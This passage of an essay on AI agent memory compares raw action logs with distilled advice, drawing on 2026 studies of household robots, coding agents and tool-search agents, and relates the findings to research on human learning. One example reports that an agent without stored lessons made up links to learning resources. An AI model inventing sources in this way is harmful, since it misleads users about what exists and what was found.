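A log of the easier task shows the agent picking something up and putting it down without washing it. An agent that copies this will fail the harder task, whereas advice to look on the countertops first helps with both. In the household tests, adding the easier-task logs lowered success by 26 points on the 46 tasks that the agent could not solve without memory, and raised it slightly on the other 54.

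Although the logs of the easier task got in the way of better ones, the agent with both sets of logs in the house still solved 71 percent of tasks, compared with 54 percent with no memory. It finished almost level with the agent that had advice, which gained more partly because it started from a much lower score. The agent with logs fell below its score without memory only in the grid world, by three points. When the agent practised the harder task before the easier one, logs and advice had similar effects.

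The experiment used one language model and two runs. If the 200 test attempts behind each figure were independent, the standard error of a difference between two figures would be 4 to 5 points, so any one of these effects could be largely due to chance. Their agreement across two quite different worlds is stronger evidence.

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a similar result. It tested a coding agent on six sets of programming problems, each time giving the agent only records from the other five. This test comes closest to the survey's highest grade of transfer. The agent solved 52.3 percent of the problems with no records, 53.4 percent with logs of commands and results, and 56.0 percent with general advice. Extracted workflows and summaries, two formats between logs and general advice, gave scores between those two. The gains are small, and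 logs lowered the score on two of the six sets. The agent benefited mostly from working habits, such as inspecting the existing code before changing it and checking the result afterwards, and hardly ever from pieces of a solution. Cockpit resource management likewise gave the crew of Flight 232 working habits rather than a solution to their emergency.

Advice can also be too general to help. In the warehouse, general navigation advice did not help from any starting point, and when a passage was blocked, robots given the advice succeeded less than half as often as robots without records. In the lift lobby, the exact commands saved far more time than the written summary. Logs worked best when the agent could repeat the recorded actions, and advice when those actions no longer fitted but the reason behind them still held.

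Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, found that distillation helps when it pools experience from different places. A simulated ball rolls through a circular maze whose gates change between visits. The state of the gates on one ring matches the state on the next with probability 1 − ε, so with ε = 0.1, no method can predict the next ring with more than 90 percent accuracy. A simple learning program that pooled its experience from every part of the maze came close to that limit after 64 visits. At a place missing from all its training, it was right 89.8 percent of the time, while programs that stored whole visits, or kept a separate history for each place, managed about 56.6 percent. When Sun set ε to 0.5, the past held no information about the next ring, and extra visits did not help. Kahneman and Klein's requirement of a regular environment therefore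 applies to records as well as to intuition.

An agent can keep both logs and advice. The survey recommends linking each piece of advice to the log behind it, partly because when models repeatedly rewrite their stored lessons, the lessons become more useful at first and less useful later. Garcia de Paredes made a similar argument about military lessons. But storing more can hurt performance. After Hu and colleagues' agent filled its memory with hundreds of nearly identical pieces of advice on searching the grid world, the software kept retrieving those instead of the older advice. In one setup, the agent's success on the earlier task fell by ten points, even though every old record was still stored.

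### Lessons from failure, and from somebody else's work

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares lessons drawn from failures with lessons drawn from successes. The researchers invented four users, such as a student and a shopper on a budget, each with a sequence of 200 requests. For each request, an agent running on GPT-5.5 had to search hundreds of tools for the right ones. After every 20 requests, a model reviewed the logs without seeing the correct answers and updated two lists of up to ten lessons each, one of what had worked and one of what had gone wrong and how to avoid it. A single attempt could contribute to both lists, because a successful attempt may include mistakes. Each row of the table covers 720 requests.

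| Lessons supplied | Needed tools found | Relevant tool calls that were correct | Turns taken | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

One request was for a fact about the number 42, some learning resources and an example of how to use the word "excellent". Without lessons, the agent made one broad search, found only a dictionary, and made up links to the resources. With both kinds of lesson, it searched for each item separately and found tools for all three.

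Lessons from failures led the agent to look further, while those from successes led it to work efficiently. The second effect resembles what happened with the students who read about the fortress and then proposed fewer other ideas. However, the three sets of lessons did not differ reliably in the number of correct answers, so the study gives no reason to prefer failures overall. The lessons differ in form as well as origin, since those from failures are warnings and corrections. The agent was also mostly learning from its own work, unlike the firefighters and heart surgeons who seemed to learn more from other people's errors.

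The researchers also swapped lessons between the two users whose requests had least in common, an office worker and someone interested mainly in games and music. The agent answered 72 percent of requests correctly with no lessons, 75 percent with the other user's finished lessons, which it could not change, and 78 percent with lessons built up from the user's own requests. The borrowed lessons therefore gave about half the improvement of the user's own. When the agent started with the borrowed lessons and kept revising them, it reached 78.5 percent, about the same as when it built its lessons from scratch. The same model served both users, so the swap tested whether lessons transfer between subjects, not between learners.

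### Where agents and people part ways

Like people, memory software tends to retrieve cases by surface similarity. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LifeMem* that an agent transferred more of what it had learned between tasks when their system grouped logs by the underlying workflow. Comparing cases helps people in a similar way.

Software that puts a retrieved record in front of an agent in effect gives it the hint that most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed. Agents fail when they should set the record aside. That makes them a better model of Johnson's advisers arguing about Korea than of a pilot who has to recall an accident report unprompted.

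An agent's record can also be far more complete than a human one. Astra gained most from a file of exact joint angles that it could send straight to the robot's arm, whereas a pilot cannot load someone else's hand movements from a report. The written summary, which was the closest equivalent to an accident report, helped little. Successful transfer between robots may therefore be weaker evidence about learning from reading than about copying a movement.

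Models also seem to need less material than people do to distill a lesson. Gick and Holyoak's students needed two stories, but Hu and colleagues' model drew useful advice from one log at a time, perhaps because its training had already supplied thousands of comparable cases. An experiment can remove the log but not the training, so it measures what one more case adds for a model that has already read very widely.

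The tasks were also very different from emergencies. Even with the best record, Astra took more than five minutes to press a lift button, and failing an errand in the warehouse had no consequences. The blocked passage was the closest to a novel crisis, because the remembered response no longer worked. In that task, the most useful form of record raised the success rate from 10 to 37 percent.
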